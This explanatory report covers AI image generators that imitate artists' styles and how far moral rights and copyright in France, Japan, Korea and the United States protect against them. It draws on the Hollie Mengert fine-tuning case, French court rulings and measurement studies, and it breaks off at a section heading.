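# AI Imitation of Artists' Styles and Moral Rights in France, Japan, Korea and the United States

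## Moral rights, artistic style and image generators

Moral rights are an author's personal, non-financial rights over a work. The main ones are the right of attribution (to be named as the work's author) and the right of integrity (to object to changes to the work or, in some laws, to uses of it that harm the author's honour or reputation). Artists and legal scholars have asked whether these rights help against image generators, AI models that can produce a picture in a named artist's style within seconds. Copyright law in most countries does not protect style, meaning the recurring features of an artist's work (line, colour, composition, subject) as distinct from any single picture.

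Most of what people do with image generators is closest to painting a new landscape in a well-known painter's palette and brushwork and signing it honestly. This copies no picture and deceives nobody, and the painter ordinarily has no claim. The painter is in a stronger position if a dealer paints a landscape and signs it with the painter's name, or if a hotel paints over a corner of one of the painter's canvases that it owns. Most legal systems give the painter some remedy for the false signature, though not always under the heading of moral rights, and the right of integrity is meant to protect against alterations like the hotel's.

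### Moral rights and economic rights

Economic rights are the rights to control and be paid for copying, adapting and distributing a work. Many illustrators sell these rights to publishers but keep their moral rights. The term "moral rights" translates the French *droit moral*. *Deconstructing Moral Rights* (Rigamonti, 2006) points out that the English term is slightly misleading, because "moral" is meant to contrast with "economic", not "immoral". The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for copyright and patents, gives the usual justification for moral rights in its *Guide to the Berne Convention* (1978). It says that a work reflects the personality of its creator, whereas economic rights reflect the creator's need "to keep body and soul together".

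Rigamonti describes a traditional French, German and Italian account in which a moral right belongs to the human being who made the work, attaches to a particular copyrightable work, and cannot pass to anyone else during the author's life. Courts enforce the requirement of a human creator. One German court, for example, rejected a film production company's claim to be named in a distributor's press materials because companies have no moral rights.

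The link to a particular work is important in cases of style imitation, where someone makes new pictures with an artist's recurring features without copying a particular work. Rigamonti observes that authors who still own their copyright seldom need moral rights against an outsider, because copying or altering the work without permission already infringes their economic rights. Moral rights claims without an economic claim are rare and controversial. An artist who objects to a new picture in a familiar style would usually have to rely on moral rights alone, because the new picture does not reproduce any of the artist's existing ones.

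### What Article 6bis requires

The Berne Convention of 1886, the main international copyright treaty, has included an article on moral rights, Article 6bis, since 1928. The current text, published by WIPO, gives authors the right to claim authorship of their work. They may also object to any distortion, mutilation or other change to the work, or "other derogatory action" in relation to it, that would harm their honour or reputation. Authors keep both rights after selling their economic rights. After an author's death, both rights must last at least as long as the economic rights, except in countries whose law did not protect both after death when they joined the current version.

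An objection under the second part of the article therefore requires an existing work, an act that changes the work or is derogatory in relation to it, and prejudice to the author's honour or reputation. The member countries added the words "other derogatory action" in 1948, which, according to the WIPO *Guide*, emphasised that an author's reputation can suffer even when nobody has distorted or modified the work. Rigamonti reports a French case of roughly this kind, in which an advertiser used the mime Marcel Marceau's character Bip without permission to promote a homeopathic drug in a medical journal. The court found a violation of Marceau's moral rights.

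Article 6bis refers throughout to "the work" or "the said work". Under the treaty, that wording makes a complaint about style alone very unlikely to succeed, because a new picture in an existing style is a different work and making it does not alter the earlier ones. One could argue that a flood of imitations is a derogatory action in relation to the originals, and the *Guide* does call the formula "very elastic". But the action must still relate to a particular work, and a style is something an artist's pictures have in common.

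The treaty sets a minimum, and its Article 19 lets countries give authors more protection. French law bars changes to most works whether or not they damage the author's reputation, according to Rigamonti. Article 20 of Japan's copyright act forbids modifications contrary to the author's intention, according to *Copyright Law of Japan*, a translation from the country's Copyright Research and Information Center (CRIC). The Korean act, as given in the Korea Copyright Commission's *Copyright law*, treats any use of a work that is prejudicial to the author's honour or reputation as an infringement of moral rights, even if the work is unchanged. All three countries' rules concern works the author made.

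International pressure to apply Article 6bis is weak. The Berne Convention leaves remedies to the law of the country where the author seeks protection. TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, incorporates most of Berne, but governments cannot use the organization's dispute procedure to enforce moral rights, as Rigamonti explains.

### Why copyright leaves style free

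Copyright protects expression, meaning the particular lines, words or notes an author has set down, but not the ideas behind them. In the United States, section 102(b) of the Copyright Act excludes ideas, methods, concepts and principles from protection. An artist who draws a lighthouse in a storm can stop others from copying that drawing or adapting it closely, but not from drawing their own lighthouse in a storm with the same heavy outlines and flat greys.

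The U.S. Copyright Office's July 2024 report, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1*, draws heavily on public comments to explain why stylistic features such as heavy outlines and flat greys count as an idea. The Office concluded that the elements of an artist's style are in most cases hard to define separately from a particular work. The copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson went further in her comments, arguing that a style one can identify only by considering several works together is far too abstract to protect. An artist who sued over a style would have to tell the court where that style ends, which is harder than comparing a picture with an alleged copy. Every other artist working in the same tradition would also need to know that limit before starting work.

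There are also policy reasons not to protect style. Google and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged the Office to keep style free for later creators to build on. Google has a commercial interest in that outcome, but the argument is much older than image generators. Artists learn by imitation, and members of a school or genre share a style. If Picasso or Braque had owned Cubism, for example, the other would have needed a licence to paint in that style.

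The line between style and expression is less clear than this suggests. Benjamin Sobel, a legal scholar whose work the Office cites as a contrary view, argues that some of what people call style is copyrightable some of the time, and that courts regularly protect interests that span several works. Adobe proposed a new federal right, separate from copyright, for artists whose personal style someone intentionally imitates with AI for commercial gain. The Office acknowledged that the artists' concerns were serious but did not recommend protecting style in the federal law it was proposing against digital replicas of people. It thought that existing laws on trademarks, unfair competition and the commercial use of a person's identity might deal with unfair or deceptive cases, and was open to reconsidering if they did not.

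The Copyright Act may still provide a remedy if a request for a picture "in the style of" an artist yields something that reproduces protectable elements of one of that artist's works. The US Copyright Office added that using an artist's pictures to train a model that imitates them can also support an infringement claim in some situations. Both claims concern economic rights in particular works. The position on style is similar in Europe, where the European Commission's IP Helpdesk advises in *Studio Ghibli vs AI* (2025) that intellectual property law protects the works that embody an artist's style but not the style as such.

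### What image generators change

An image generator is a model that produces pictures from a text description, an example picture or both. Its developers train it on a very large number of pictures, usually with captions, adjusting its internal numerical settings little by little until it can turn a description into a picture that fits. The user supplies a prompt, the text or picture that determines what the generator makes. One hypothetical prompt in the comments to the Copyright Office is for a dog in a spacesuit on the moon, as an oil painting in the style of Paul Cézanne. To match one artist more closely, a user can fine-tune an existing model by training it further on a small set of that artist's pictures. Imitation is an old practice, but human imitators had to learn the artist's manner and make each picture by hand, and the time and labour involved kept their numbers down. Commenters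 told the Office that a generator removes this limit and offers a virtually unlimited supply of material that evokes one person's work. Ten honest imitators may do a painter little harm, but several thousand pictures in a week can compete with the painter for commissions and make the painter's own work hard to find, even if no single picture would be worth a lawsuit.

### Three complaints

Scholars often describe the resulting grievances in terms of moral rights. In *AI, Artists, and Anti-Moral Rights*, Bambauer and Woods (2024) write that recent American bills against AI replicas are at their core attempts to protect the interests behind attribution and integrity. They say much the same of the Hollywood writers' and actors' unions that went on strike in 2023, which wanted control over their members' work, proper credit for it, and no credit to members for AI-generated work they had no part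 in. This is a convincing account of what people want, but existing moral rights are narrower, and how much narrower depends on the artist's complaint.

Many artists object that they get no source credit, meaning that nobody names the artists whose works were used to train a model or influenced one of its images. The copyright scholar Jane C. Ginsburg notes that most national copyright laws guarantee a right of attribution, but that right concerns the author's name on the author's own work. A human painter who has absorbed Cézanne's manner has no legal duty to credit him, and requiring source credit for AI images would create a new obligation based on influence instead of authorship. It could also hurt the artists it is meant to help, by putting their names next to pictures that they did not make and may dislike.

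False attribution means presenting someone as the author of a work that person did not make. A user of an image generator does this by posting a generated picture under the name of the artist in the prompt. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, asked the US Copyright Office for a ban on the unauthorised use of authors' names in connection with AI-generated material.

The Berne Convention does not expressly state a right against false attribution. Article 6bis grants a right to claim authorship "of the work", which presupposes that the claimant made it. The WIPO *Guide* nevertheless reads the right into the article, on the ground that authors may refuse to have their names applied to works that are not theirs. An older U.S. Copyright Office study also lists protection against false attribution among moral rights. Rigamonti disagrees, reasoning that moral rights are rights in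 works, while the victim of a false attribution need not be the author of any work. A footballer whose name appears on someone else's memoir suffers the same wrong as a novelist would. French courts have occasionally applied the statutory right of attribution to such cases, and French scholars have criticised them for it. German courts refuse to extend the moral right to these cases but tend to grant relief on other grounds.

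Rigamonti's argument about the treaty's wording is stronger, and the *Guide* is only commentary. The classification still matters in practice, because moral rights statutes have different rules from trademark law or a general right in one's name on who may sue and for how long after the artist's death.

An artist's reputation can also suffer by association, without any false statement about authorship. An anonymous artist told the Copyright Office that on 29 November 2023 the top Google result for the American artist Kelly McKernan was an AI-generated imitation of McKernan's style. The commenter described artists as "competing with a distorted version of themselves". One report of one search cannot show how common the problem is, but a gallery or art director who saw such a result could get the wrong idea of McKernan's work. Samuelson raised the related worry that, because users type artists'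 names into prompts, the public may come to associate an artist with far more pictures by other people than the artist has ever made.

Harm by association resembles the harm that the right of integrity guards against, since Article 6bis also concerns honour and reputation. But it often doesn't involve the author's work. Unlike the hotel in the example above, a user who generates a clumsy or offensive picture in McKernan's style has done nothing to the artist's own canvases.

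### Duration and waiver in the four countries

France, Japan, Korea and the United States all belong to the Berne Convention, but they differ on how long moral rights last and on whether an author can waive them (agree not to enforce them). Duration determines whether anyone can enforce the rights after an artist dies. Waiver matters to living artists who sign contracts with studios, publishers or platforms that want to avoid later claims.

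After a Korean author's death, only the surviving spouse, children, parents, grandchildren, grandparents and siblings, or the executor of the will, may act to protect the author's moral rights, so protection depends in practice on one of them being alive and willing. In Japan, according to CRIC's *Copyright System in Japan*, acts that would infringe moral rights remain unlawful after the author's death. The French rules below come from Rigamonti, and the US rules come from the legal guide *Moral Rights in U.S. Copyright Law*. The main federal law in the United States is the Visual Artists Rights Act of 1990 (VARA).

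| Country | Main source of law | Duration | Can the author waive the rights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Intellectual Property Code, Article L.121-1 | Perpetual; the rights pass to the author's heirs | No; the author can neither transfer nor relinquish them |
| Japan | Copyright Act, Articles 18–20 and 59–60 | Author's life, with a continuing ban on infringing acts after death | No express rule; transfer is impossible |
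| Korea | Copyright Act, Articles 11–14 | Author's life, after which close family or the executor can act | No express rule; transfer is impossible |
| United States | VARA, section 106A of the Copyright Act | Author's life | Yes, in writing |

The bans on transfer listed for Japan and Korea prevent a client from owning an illustrator's moral rights, but they do not settle whether the illustrator can make a binding promise not to exercise them.

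American law may not meet the requirements of the Berne Convention. According to the WIPO *Guide*, Article 6bis forbids the complete extinction of moral rights when an author dies, but the rights under VARA end at death. Bambauer and Woods say the consensus is that the statute falls short of Berne. The U.S. Copyright Office viewed the American system as a whole more favourably, concluding in *Copyright Office Releases Moral Rights Report* (2019) that its mixture of federal and state laws continues to provide important protections.

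## Hollie Mengert's illustrations: how a model copies a style

In the autumn of 2022, friends and fans told Hollie Mengert, an illustrator and character designer in Los Angeles, that someone had trained an AI model to imitate her style. A Reddit user called MysteryInc152 had fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download and modify, on 32 of her illustrations. He put the model online for anyone to use. Users could generate images in her style by including "holliemengert artstyle" in a prompt. The writer Andy Baio interviewed Mengert and the model's creator for *Invasive Diffusion* (2022), and later accounts of the case rely on his report.

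MysteryInc152 was Ogbogu Kalu, a Nigerian mechanical engineering student living in Canada. He wanted to make comic books and had trouble getting a consistent comic style out of Stable Diffusion. He discovered Mengert's work while helping another user who was struggling to fine-tune a model on it. Kalu told Baio that the training took about two and a half hours on a rented graphics processor and cost less than $2. Those figures are Kalu's own, but they are believable because Baio fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 30 photographs of himself in about 20 minutes, for about $0.40.

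Mengert said she would have refused permission. She could not have given it for all 32 pictures, because some belonged to clients such as Disney and Penguin Random House, so the clients would presumably have to bring any claim over the copying of those pictures. She also thought the model had failed to reproduce most of what people hire her for. It had picked up brush textures and some colours, which she considered the most superficial part of her work, but not her characters. She was bothered most that her name was, in her words, "still part of the tool".

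Kalu thought he had acted legally, since nobody can copyright a style and a court would probably find the training to be fair use (the American doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying). But he conceded that this case was different because it "directly uses the work of the artists themselves to replace them". When Baio passed on Mengert's objection, Kalu renamed the model Illustration-Diffusion and added a note that she was not affiliated with it. Two days later he released another model, trained on 40 images by the comic book artist James Daly III.

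Kalu had put Mengert's name on the model so that he would not seem to be hiding her influence. Many artists say they want this kind of source credit, but it made things worse for Mengert because it tied her to pictures she had not made and did not think were good.

### An artist's name in the prompt

Kalu needed 32 pictures and some technical skill. A user who wants to imitate a more famous artist can often just type the artist's name, because the captions of paintings in a generator's training data often include it. A text encoder converts captions and prompts into numbers. To make a new picture, the generator starts from random noise and removes it in steps, and the numbers for the prompt steer each step. If a name appeared with enough similar pictures in training, it steers the result towards the features those pictures share.

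In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated how many training pictures a model needs to imitate a style. For two sets of 400 art styles, one classical and one modern, they counted the pictures of each style in the training data of early Stable Diffusion versions. They then generated 1,000 images per style and scored their likeness to the training pictures. The scores jumped at 112 training pictures for the classical set and 198 for the modern set in versions 1.1 and 1.5, and at 185 and 241 in version 2.1. Van Gogh had about 213,000. The estimate assumes that every picture of a style contributes equally to the model's learning, which the researchers admit is a simplification, and they do not claim that it applies to other generators. It fits Baio's observation that Stable Diffusion could at first imitate only artists and celebrities who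 were well represented in its training data.

In *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images*, Su, Shechtman and colleagues (2025) found that an artist's name often had little or no effect on two newer open models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, even in a short prompt. They suspect that the developers had filtered the training data. They add that such models may still be able to produce the style if the user describes it, so filtering out names would not necessarily remove the style.

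Van Gogh's name still has a strong effect. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Starry Night*, gave four open models, including a version of FLUX, 1,000 neutral scene descriptions with his name attached. The models added an unrequested swirling sky like the one in *The Starry Night* to about 55% of the pictures, and about 52% had a saturated blue and yellow palette regardless of the scene. The two findings are compatible if names work best for long-dead artists whose pictures are widely reproduced and whom developers have no legal reason to filter out.

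The evidence of this method is the prompt, which is stored in the user's account or the company's records and does not appear in the finished picture. Su and colleagues tested how well software can identify the named artist from the picture alone, using 1.95 million generated images and 110 artists. No method exceeded 91% accuracy, and results were worse for long prompts and for prompts that named several artists. The best methods for detecting whether a prompt had named any artist at all were right 92.5% of the time for short prompts but only 70.7% for long ones, where guessing would give 50%. An artist who cannot get the prompt will therefore often struggle to prove that someone used their name.

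### Fine-tuning on a small set of pictures

Fine-tuning made it possible to imitate less famous artists. Kalu used DreamBooth, a technique that Google researchers announced in August 2022. They withheld their code because of the risk of misuse, but an engineer at Amazon's cloud division published a version for Stable Diffusion 11 days later.

*StyleGuard* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how people use DreamBooth to copy a style, often with as few as 20 works. The user pairs each picture with a short caption that contains a made-up word, such as "a [V] painting". The software adds noise to the pictures, has the model predict that noise, and adjusts the model's settings to reduce the error. After many rounds, using the made-up word in a prompt makes the model reproduce what the pictures have in common. The software also trains the model on ordinary captions, such as "a painting",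 so that the new style does not spread to every painting it makes. Kalu's model used Mengert's name instead of a made-up word, but any string of letters would have worked.

DreamBooth in its original form produces a complete new copy of the generator. Most people now share a much smaller add-on file called a LoRA (short for low-rank adaptation). A generator keeps what it has learned in large tables of numbers. LoRA leaves each such table, W, unchanged and learns two narrow tables, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. For an input x, the adapted layer then computes

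h = Wx + (α/r)BAx

where r is the width of the narrow tables and α is a constant that sets the strength of the change. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. With r = 16, B and A together contain only 32,000, which makes the file cheap to train and easy to pass around. Liu, Takikawa and Jacobson (2024), in *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures*, put the number of pictures needed at 10 to 20. They counted more than 225,000 add-on models on the sharing site Civitai in May 2025, some for styles and some for particular subjects, and 97% of them were LoRAs.

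Fine-tuning leaves more evidence than a prompt does, but the artist may not be able to obtain it. The best evidence would be the training pictures, which people who share these models rarely publish. The name on the file is the easiest evidence to find but also the easiest to change, as Kalu's renaming showed. Sites that host such models do little to check the name. *What Lurks Within?* (2025) notes that their auditing relies heavily on tags that uploaders supply.

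The file itself may be useful evidence. Liu and colleagues trained several thousand LoRAs on paintings by 140 artists, using 15 pictures for most of them, and compared the numbers inside the files without generating any images. Files trained on the same artist grouped closely, even though their training sets shared only 37% of their pictures on average. An expert witness could in principle train a few LoRAs on an artist's known work and check whether a suspect file falls into the same group. But the researchers used the same base model and training settings throughout, while the files on a site like Civitai differ in both.

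The pictures a fine-tuned model produces are weaker evidence of what it was trained on. In *SpectralCanary*, Ho, Satheesh and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can learn the style of a collection without reproducing any picture in it. They propose that the owner blend a faint hidden signal into every picture before publishing it, but this doesn't help with work already online.

### A reference picture with no name

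Many current generators accept a picture as part of the prompt, so a user can upload one of the artist's works and ask for something new in the same style. The generator converts the picture into numbers that steer the result, much as it does with words, without changing its own settings. The user doesn't have to train the model or name the artist, and the artist can be unknown. The imitation may be less exact than with fine-tuning. In a Monet example in *StyleProtect* (2025), a model fine-tuned on his paintings kept to his style more faithfully and consistently than an unchanged model given one Monet as a reference.

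In *The Art That Poses Back*, Dinu, Mihail and colleagues (2026) tried the method with the artists' consent. Twelve contemporary artists from five European countries each lent three works, and ChatGPT made two new pictures from each. The prompt asked for a picture "in the spirit, technique and style of the artist" with a different composition and concept, and said that the original artist should be recognisable. It named no artist, so a filter that blocks artists' names would not have stopped it.

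This method leaves a copy of the uploaded work in the user's account or the company's records. For a legal claim, that copy is better evidence than a name because it identifies the particular picture the user put into the system. But users can avoid giving the work to the company that makes the final image. *Salvation Lies Within* (2026) describes software that writes out a style as text instructions, including exact colour codes. The same instructions worked on GPT-Image-2.5-Flare and Nano-Banana-2-Lite, two recent commercial generators, and on an open model that does not accept reference pictures. The evidence for those three systems consists of sample images, so it is hard to tell how much of a style is lost. Still, a generator that receives only a description of line, colour and texture has no record of the artist's name or works.

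### Early tests of recognisability

Researchers have tried to measure how recognisable the imitations are. The best-known early test is *Measuring the Success of Diffusion Models at Imitating Human Artists*, by Casper, Guo and colleagues (2023). They chose 70 living artists who publish or sell their work online and who each had more than 100 images in Stable Diffusion's training data. They prompted Stable Diffusion 1.5 for "Artwork from" each artist, then used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture fits a piece of text, to choose the best label for each result from the 70 names and three generic labels such as "Digital Artwork". Over ten rounds, CLIP picked the right artist 81.0% of the time. When they repeated the procedure with 70 random names, CLIP picked the right name 8.6% of the time.

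A possible weakness is that Stable Diffusion interprets prompts with an encoder of the same type as CLIP, so both models may associate an artist's name with features that have little to do with the artist's real work. The second experiment partly addresses this by comparing pictures with pictures. For each artist, the researchers measured the distance from one real work to 10 imitations of that artist and 690 imitations of the others. For 63 of the 70 artists, the real work was significantly closer to the imitations of that artist. When the researchers assigned the real works to artists at random, the same was true for 16 artists.

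Moayeri, Basu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, got a much lower figure. They trained a classifier, part of their tool ArtSavant, on real paintings by 372 artists from the online encyclopedia WikiArt. It recognised 89.3% of the artists from real paintings outside its training data. They then used three generators of the time to make pictures from prompts combining a painting's title with the painter's name. From these pictures, the classifier recognised only 20.2% of the artists on average. Sixteen artists had very high scores. Most were as famous as Monet, but the group also included living artists such as Cindy Sherman and Jacek Yerka.

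The gap between 81% and 20% comes mostly from differences in test design. CLIP only had to pick the best fit among 73 labels for a single picture. ArtSavant had to match at least half of an artist's generated pictures to the right artist out of 372, and it could also return no match. The first test used digital artists, while the second used painters from an art encyclopedia, some of whom worked in almost identical styles. Neither percentage is a general rate of style copying, and both describe generators that are now several years out of date.

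### Measurements on newer generators

The study with the twelve artists is more useful for understanding current generators, because the artists themselves also judged the imitations. They rated how far they recognised their own artistic language in the results, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (completely). ChatGPT's pictures averaged 3.58. Dinu, Mihail and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Back with a Copy*, then repeated the experiment with Google's Gemini 3 Pro Nano Banana, using the same works and prompt, and the average rose to 4.99. The size of the increase is uncertain, because ratings varied a lot between artists and most of the twelve belong to the same gallery. Newer generators are already in use and may well do better.

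The researchers also compared the pictures using five software models, each of which responds to different features. Both generators' pictures matched the originals closely in texture and colour, but much less closely in composition. This fits Mengert's complaint that her imitator had captured only the surface, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the prompt had asked for a different composition and the five models' scores are not on a common scale.

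For *A Critical Assessment of Modern Generative Models' Ability to Replicate Artistic Styles* (2025), Asperti, George and colleagues had 12 generators imitate painting styles from the past five centuries and kept the best 953 pictures. In a public survey, people without expert knowledge mistook the generated pictures for human work less than 30% of the time. Unnatural sharpness usually gave them away. The generators included Midjourney 6.1 and FLUX 1.1 Pro, which were on the market by early 2025, so today's figure could be considerably higher.

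Software can also attribute a picture to the wrong artist. Fu and Conde (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Misinformation in Art*, tested vision language models, chatbots that can interpret pictures, on nearly 40,000 paintings by 128 artists. The chatbots had limited success in naming the painter and in spotting AI-generated images. Someone who asks a chatbot who painted an unsigned imitation may therefore be given a real artist's name, even if the person who made the picture never claimed it was that artist's work.

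### What a score proves

A high score means that a picture has features the software associates with an artist, but how impressive that is depends on what else the software could have chosen. *Measuring Similarity between Artistic and AI Generated Images using Siamese Neural Networks* (Castro Elvira, Pineda Rugerio et al., 2026) reports 99.4% accuracy on a test in which the software compared an original painting with an AI-altered version of it and an unrelated picture chosen at random. The software had to judge the altered version more similar, which most people could do at a glance. The figure is not evidence about style, because the altered version was made from the painting itself.

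Casper and colleagues argue that copyright liability should take into account how well a model can imitate an artist. This would help artists, who can test a public generator but usually cannot find out what its developers trained it on. But *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that infringement depends on copied expression, not on style, even when the style is commercially valuable. A classifier responds to palette, brushwork and favourite subjects, none of which an artist can own in general. It could correctly link a picture of a subway platform to Van Gogh even though he never painted one. Moral rights law does not help either, because the artist would still have to identify a work.

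Most imitations have no such work to identify. Moayeri and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 2 for 1,500 of Van Gogh's works by title and compared each result with the real painting. The great majority were far from duplicates, although elements of his style appeared consistently. These conditions favoured copying, because Van Gogh is one of the artists best represented in the training data and the prompts named the exact painting. A general request for an image in the style of a less famous artist should produce a near-copy even less often.

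In some cases, a particular work is still at issue. Models fine-tuned on a handful of pictures can retain some of them, and *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a method for recovering training pictures from DreamBooth and LoRA models. The *Starry Night* skies show that using a famous artist's name can also reproduce a motif from one specific painting. The risk is more obvious with reference pictures, because the generator receives the whole work as input. Philip Patkowitsch, one of the twelve artists, who had already rated ChatGPT's attempts, said that Gemini's pictures presented his works better, but only because they used parts of the original image, and that copyright infringement "would be an issue". If he is right about the reuse, he could object to it as the author of those works, whereas Mengert could not object on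 that basis to a new picture that merely looked like hers.

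## Christo's wrapped bridge and trees: style under French law

Long before image generators existed, French courts had to distinguish a work from a style in two disputes involving Christo, an artist who wrapped buildings and landscapes in cloth. In 1985 he covered the Pont-Neuf, a bridge in Paris, in polyamide fabric. INA's *Christo wraps up the Pont-Neuf* describes a plan to leave it wrapped for fifteen days. Christo went to court to stop two press agencies, Sygma and Gamma, and a company called Network from reproducing images of the bridge. A Paris judge ruled for him in urgent proceedings that September, and the Paris Court of Appeal upheld most of the order on 13 March 1986.

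The textbook chapter *Le droit d'auteur* reprints the main passages of the appeal judgment. The court acknowledged that some people had criticised the idea and that the project was partly publicity. It still found that Christo had created an original work by using silky cloth the colour of local stone, held by ropes, to bring out the clean lines of the bridge and its lamps. The judges called this an "idea", but they were describing a specific bridge wrapped in a specific fabric and colour. They barred the three companies from reproducing the site as Christo had arranged it.

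Christo lost the second case, which concerned someone else's plan to wrap the trees of the Champs-Élysées. The judgment came from the Tribunal de grande instance, a first-instance court in Paris, and Cabay (2011), in *Pratiques artistiques contemporaines et droit d'auteur*, dates it to 26 May 1987. According to Daverat's law course, *Droit de la propriété littéraire et artistique*, the plan did not infringe Christo's work because nobody can own the idea of wrapping a public monument. Christo had his own project for the same trees, and Artcurial's auction entry *Wrapped Trees* describes a lithograph he made of it in 1987. He could presumably have stopped someone from copying that print, but it gave him no right to stop others from wrapping trees.

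Christo's reputation for wrapping did not help him. The French copyright scholar Henri Desbois wrote that ideas are free to circulate "by essence and by destination", even when they are works of genius. In June 1994, for example, a designer dressed the Pont-Neuf in 32,000 pots of begonias and 40,000 metres of ivy, and a bank used a photograph of it to present financial products. The case note *Oeuvre artistique. Photographie d’un monument public décoré spécialement* (1999) reports that the Paris Court of Appeal found infringement. Copyright thus protected both Christo's wrapping of the bridge and the designer's decoration of it, but not the general idea of dressing bridges.

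The same reasoning applies to generated pictures. If someone asks an image generator for a lighthouse wrapped in cloth and rope, in the manner of Christo, the result is like the trees in that it imitates his style without copying a particular work. His estate could identify a specific work that was copied if the generator produced the Pont-Neuf in stone-coloured fabric with the ropes where Christo put them.

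French judges have not always followed this rule. Daverat lists two rulings from the 1970s that he considers inconsistent with it, one of which protected the idea of a sculpted armed hand rising from the ground. In 2008 the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, protected a conceptual artwork by Jakob Gautel that was minimal but still concrete, consisting of the word "paradis" in a particular lettering and a particular place.

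### What Article L.121-1 protects

The Pont-Neuf case was about reproduction, which is an economic right. It matters for moral rights because both kinds of right depend on the same concept of a work. Article L.121-1 of the French Intellectual Property Code gives authors a right to respect for their name, their authorship and their work. The right attaches to the author's person and is perpetual and inalienable. It is also imprescriptible, meaning it does not lapse if unused. An author can leave its exercise to someone else by will.

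French courts read the article generously. The Marceau case showed that an author can win even if nobody has altered the work. In 1965 the Cour de cassation sided with the painter Bernard Buffet, who had decorated a refrigerator as a single composition and objected when its owner tried to sell one panel separately. In the Huston ruling on colourisation, the court also applied French moral rights to an American film.

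In each of these cases, though, someone had altered or used a work the author had created. A new AI picture in a living artist's style does not alter the artist's existing pictures. The words "respect for their name" in Article L.121-1 seem to offer artists a better argument, because many users type the artist's name into the prompt, but they refer to an author's name in relation to a work. The occasional French rulings that extend them to false attribution remain controversial.

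A recent case over a T-shirt tested this point, though it did not involve AI. DDG's *Street Art, “Free Art” and Haute Couture* (2026), a law firm's account, describes a claim by the French street artist ZEUS, who paints company logos whose letters seem to melt. In 2020 he found that a couture house in the LVMH group was selling a T-shirt with its name in multicoloured, dripping letters. He sued over *Liquidated Google Black*, a painting he had begun in 2009.

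On 28 January 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal accepted that ZEUS's painting was original. The T-shirt, however, reproduced neither the Google logo nor its colours, and it had none of the painting's criticism of brands. The two shared only vertical drips, which the court treated as a general visual technique already widespread in street art and fashion. Because it found no copying of the work, the court dismissed the moral rights claim together with the copyright claim. ZEUS nevertheless had a named painting, a distinctive effect and a commercial imitator, which is more than most artists could show against a user of an image generator.

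### When a manner becomes protected expression

An official report on AI, *Rapport de mission relatif au statut des productions de l’intelligence artificielle* (Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier, 2026), is more favourable to artists. It was written for the Conseil supérieur de la propriété littéraire et artistique (CSPLA), which advises the French culture minister on copyright, but its views are only those of its authors. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier distinguish several meanings of "style". Style as a technique or a movement is an idea that anyone may use. *Style-empreinte*, or style as personal imprint, is an author's own expressive identity as it appears in detectable, material elements of the works. They think copyright protects this imprint, most clearly where it takes the form of a recognisable character or fictional world, such as Ghibli, Mario or the Batmobile. On this view, a generated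 picture "in the manner of" an artist infringes if it takes over such elements, but not if it merely evokes a movement.

In *Mio/Konektra*, decided on 4 December 2025, the EU Court of Justice held that a copy infringes when it recognisably reproduces elements that reflect the author's creative choices. Taking a small part can be enough, but a similar overall impression is not, because that test belongs to design law. Advocate General Szpunar, who advised the court, wrote that the difference between two works lies in "the details that personalise them".

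This makes the software scores in the previous section less useful, because they measure something close to the overall impression that the EU court ruled out. The artist would do better to put an earlier picture next to the generated one and mark the details that recur.

The claimant also has to show that those details were original. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier cite *Evema v Someva*, the first French ruling to apply *Mio/Konektra*. In that ruling of 9 April 2026, the French court refused to presume that an author's choices were creative. The generated picture must also derive from the earlier work, so a chance resemblance does not infringe. However, a user who had never seen the artist's picture cannot rely on good faith as a defence to a civil claim for damages.

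Older French cases support the point about characters and fictional worlds. Daverat reports that in 1985 a Paris court protected *Star Wars* against an advertisement that borrowed features of its plot and characters. In 1992 the Cour de cassation considered a claim that *The Running Man* had copied the French film *Le Prix du danger*. It held that anyone could use the theme of television's power over people's minds, but that the lower court should have asked whether the deadly game show that embodied this theme was an original element of the French film, regardless of the films' other differences.

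French law helps an illustrator with a recurring cast much more than a landscape painter with a recognisable touch. If a fine-tuned model drew one of Hollie Mengert's own characters in a new pose, she or the client who owned the character could argue that it had copied protected expression. She could then probably invoke Article L.121-1 as well, because the new picture would alter her work. If the model took only her brush textures and colours, as she thought it had, the imprint theory would give her little help. The ZEUS ruling also suggests that courts will read the theory narrowly. ZEUS's drips were material, easy to detect and closely associated with him, but the judges classed them as a technique.

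### The pastiche exception

French law lets people use a protected work for parody, pastiche or caricature, within the conventions of the genre, and EU law allows countries to have such an exception. Although pastiche in everyday speech means imitating someone's style, most users of image generators do not need the exception, because a picture that borrows only a style does not infringe. The exception matters when the picture also contains protected elements of a particular work.

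The leading cases came from a long German dispute in which members of the band Kraftwerk sued the producer Moses Pelham for looping about two seconds of one of their recordings. In its first *Pelham* judgment, in 2019, the EU Court of Justice held that a sample that is unrecognisable in the new piece does not infringe the record producer's rights. In *Mio/Konektra*, the court later extended this recognisability requirement to copyright. The second *Pelham* judgment dealt with pastiche.

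Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier draw three conditions from the second judgment. The new piece must be in recognisable artistic dialogue with the old one, differ perceptibly from it, and be a "creation". They take the last condition to require a human contribution that people can perceive in the result, and conclude that pictures generated entirely by AI will rarely qualify.

The requirement of dialogue should exclude many commercial uses. A company that wants a cheap substitute for an illustrator's drawings is not commenting on or answering them. A cartoonist who generates a scene, redraws half of it and puts a famous character in an absurd situation has a better argument, although French litigation over paintings of Tintin in the manner of Edward Hopper suggests that even human work of this kind can be contentious. The exception therefore protects automated bulk imitation least, but it matters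 only if the imitation has copied something.

### False signatures and the artist's name

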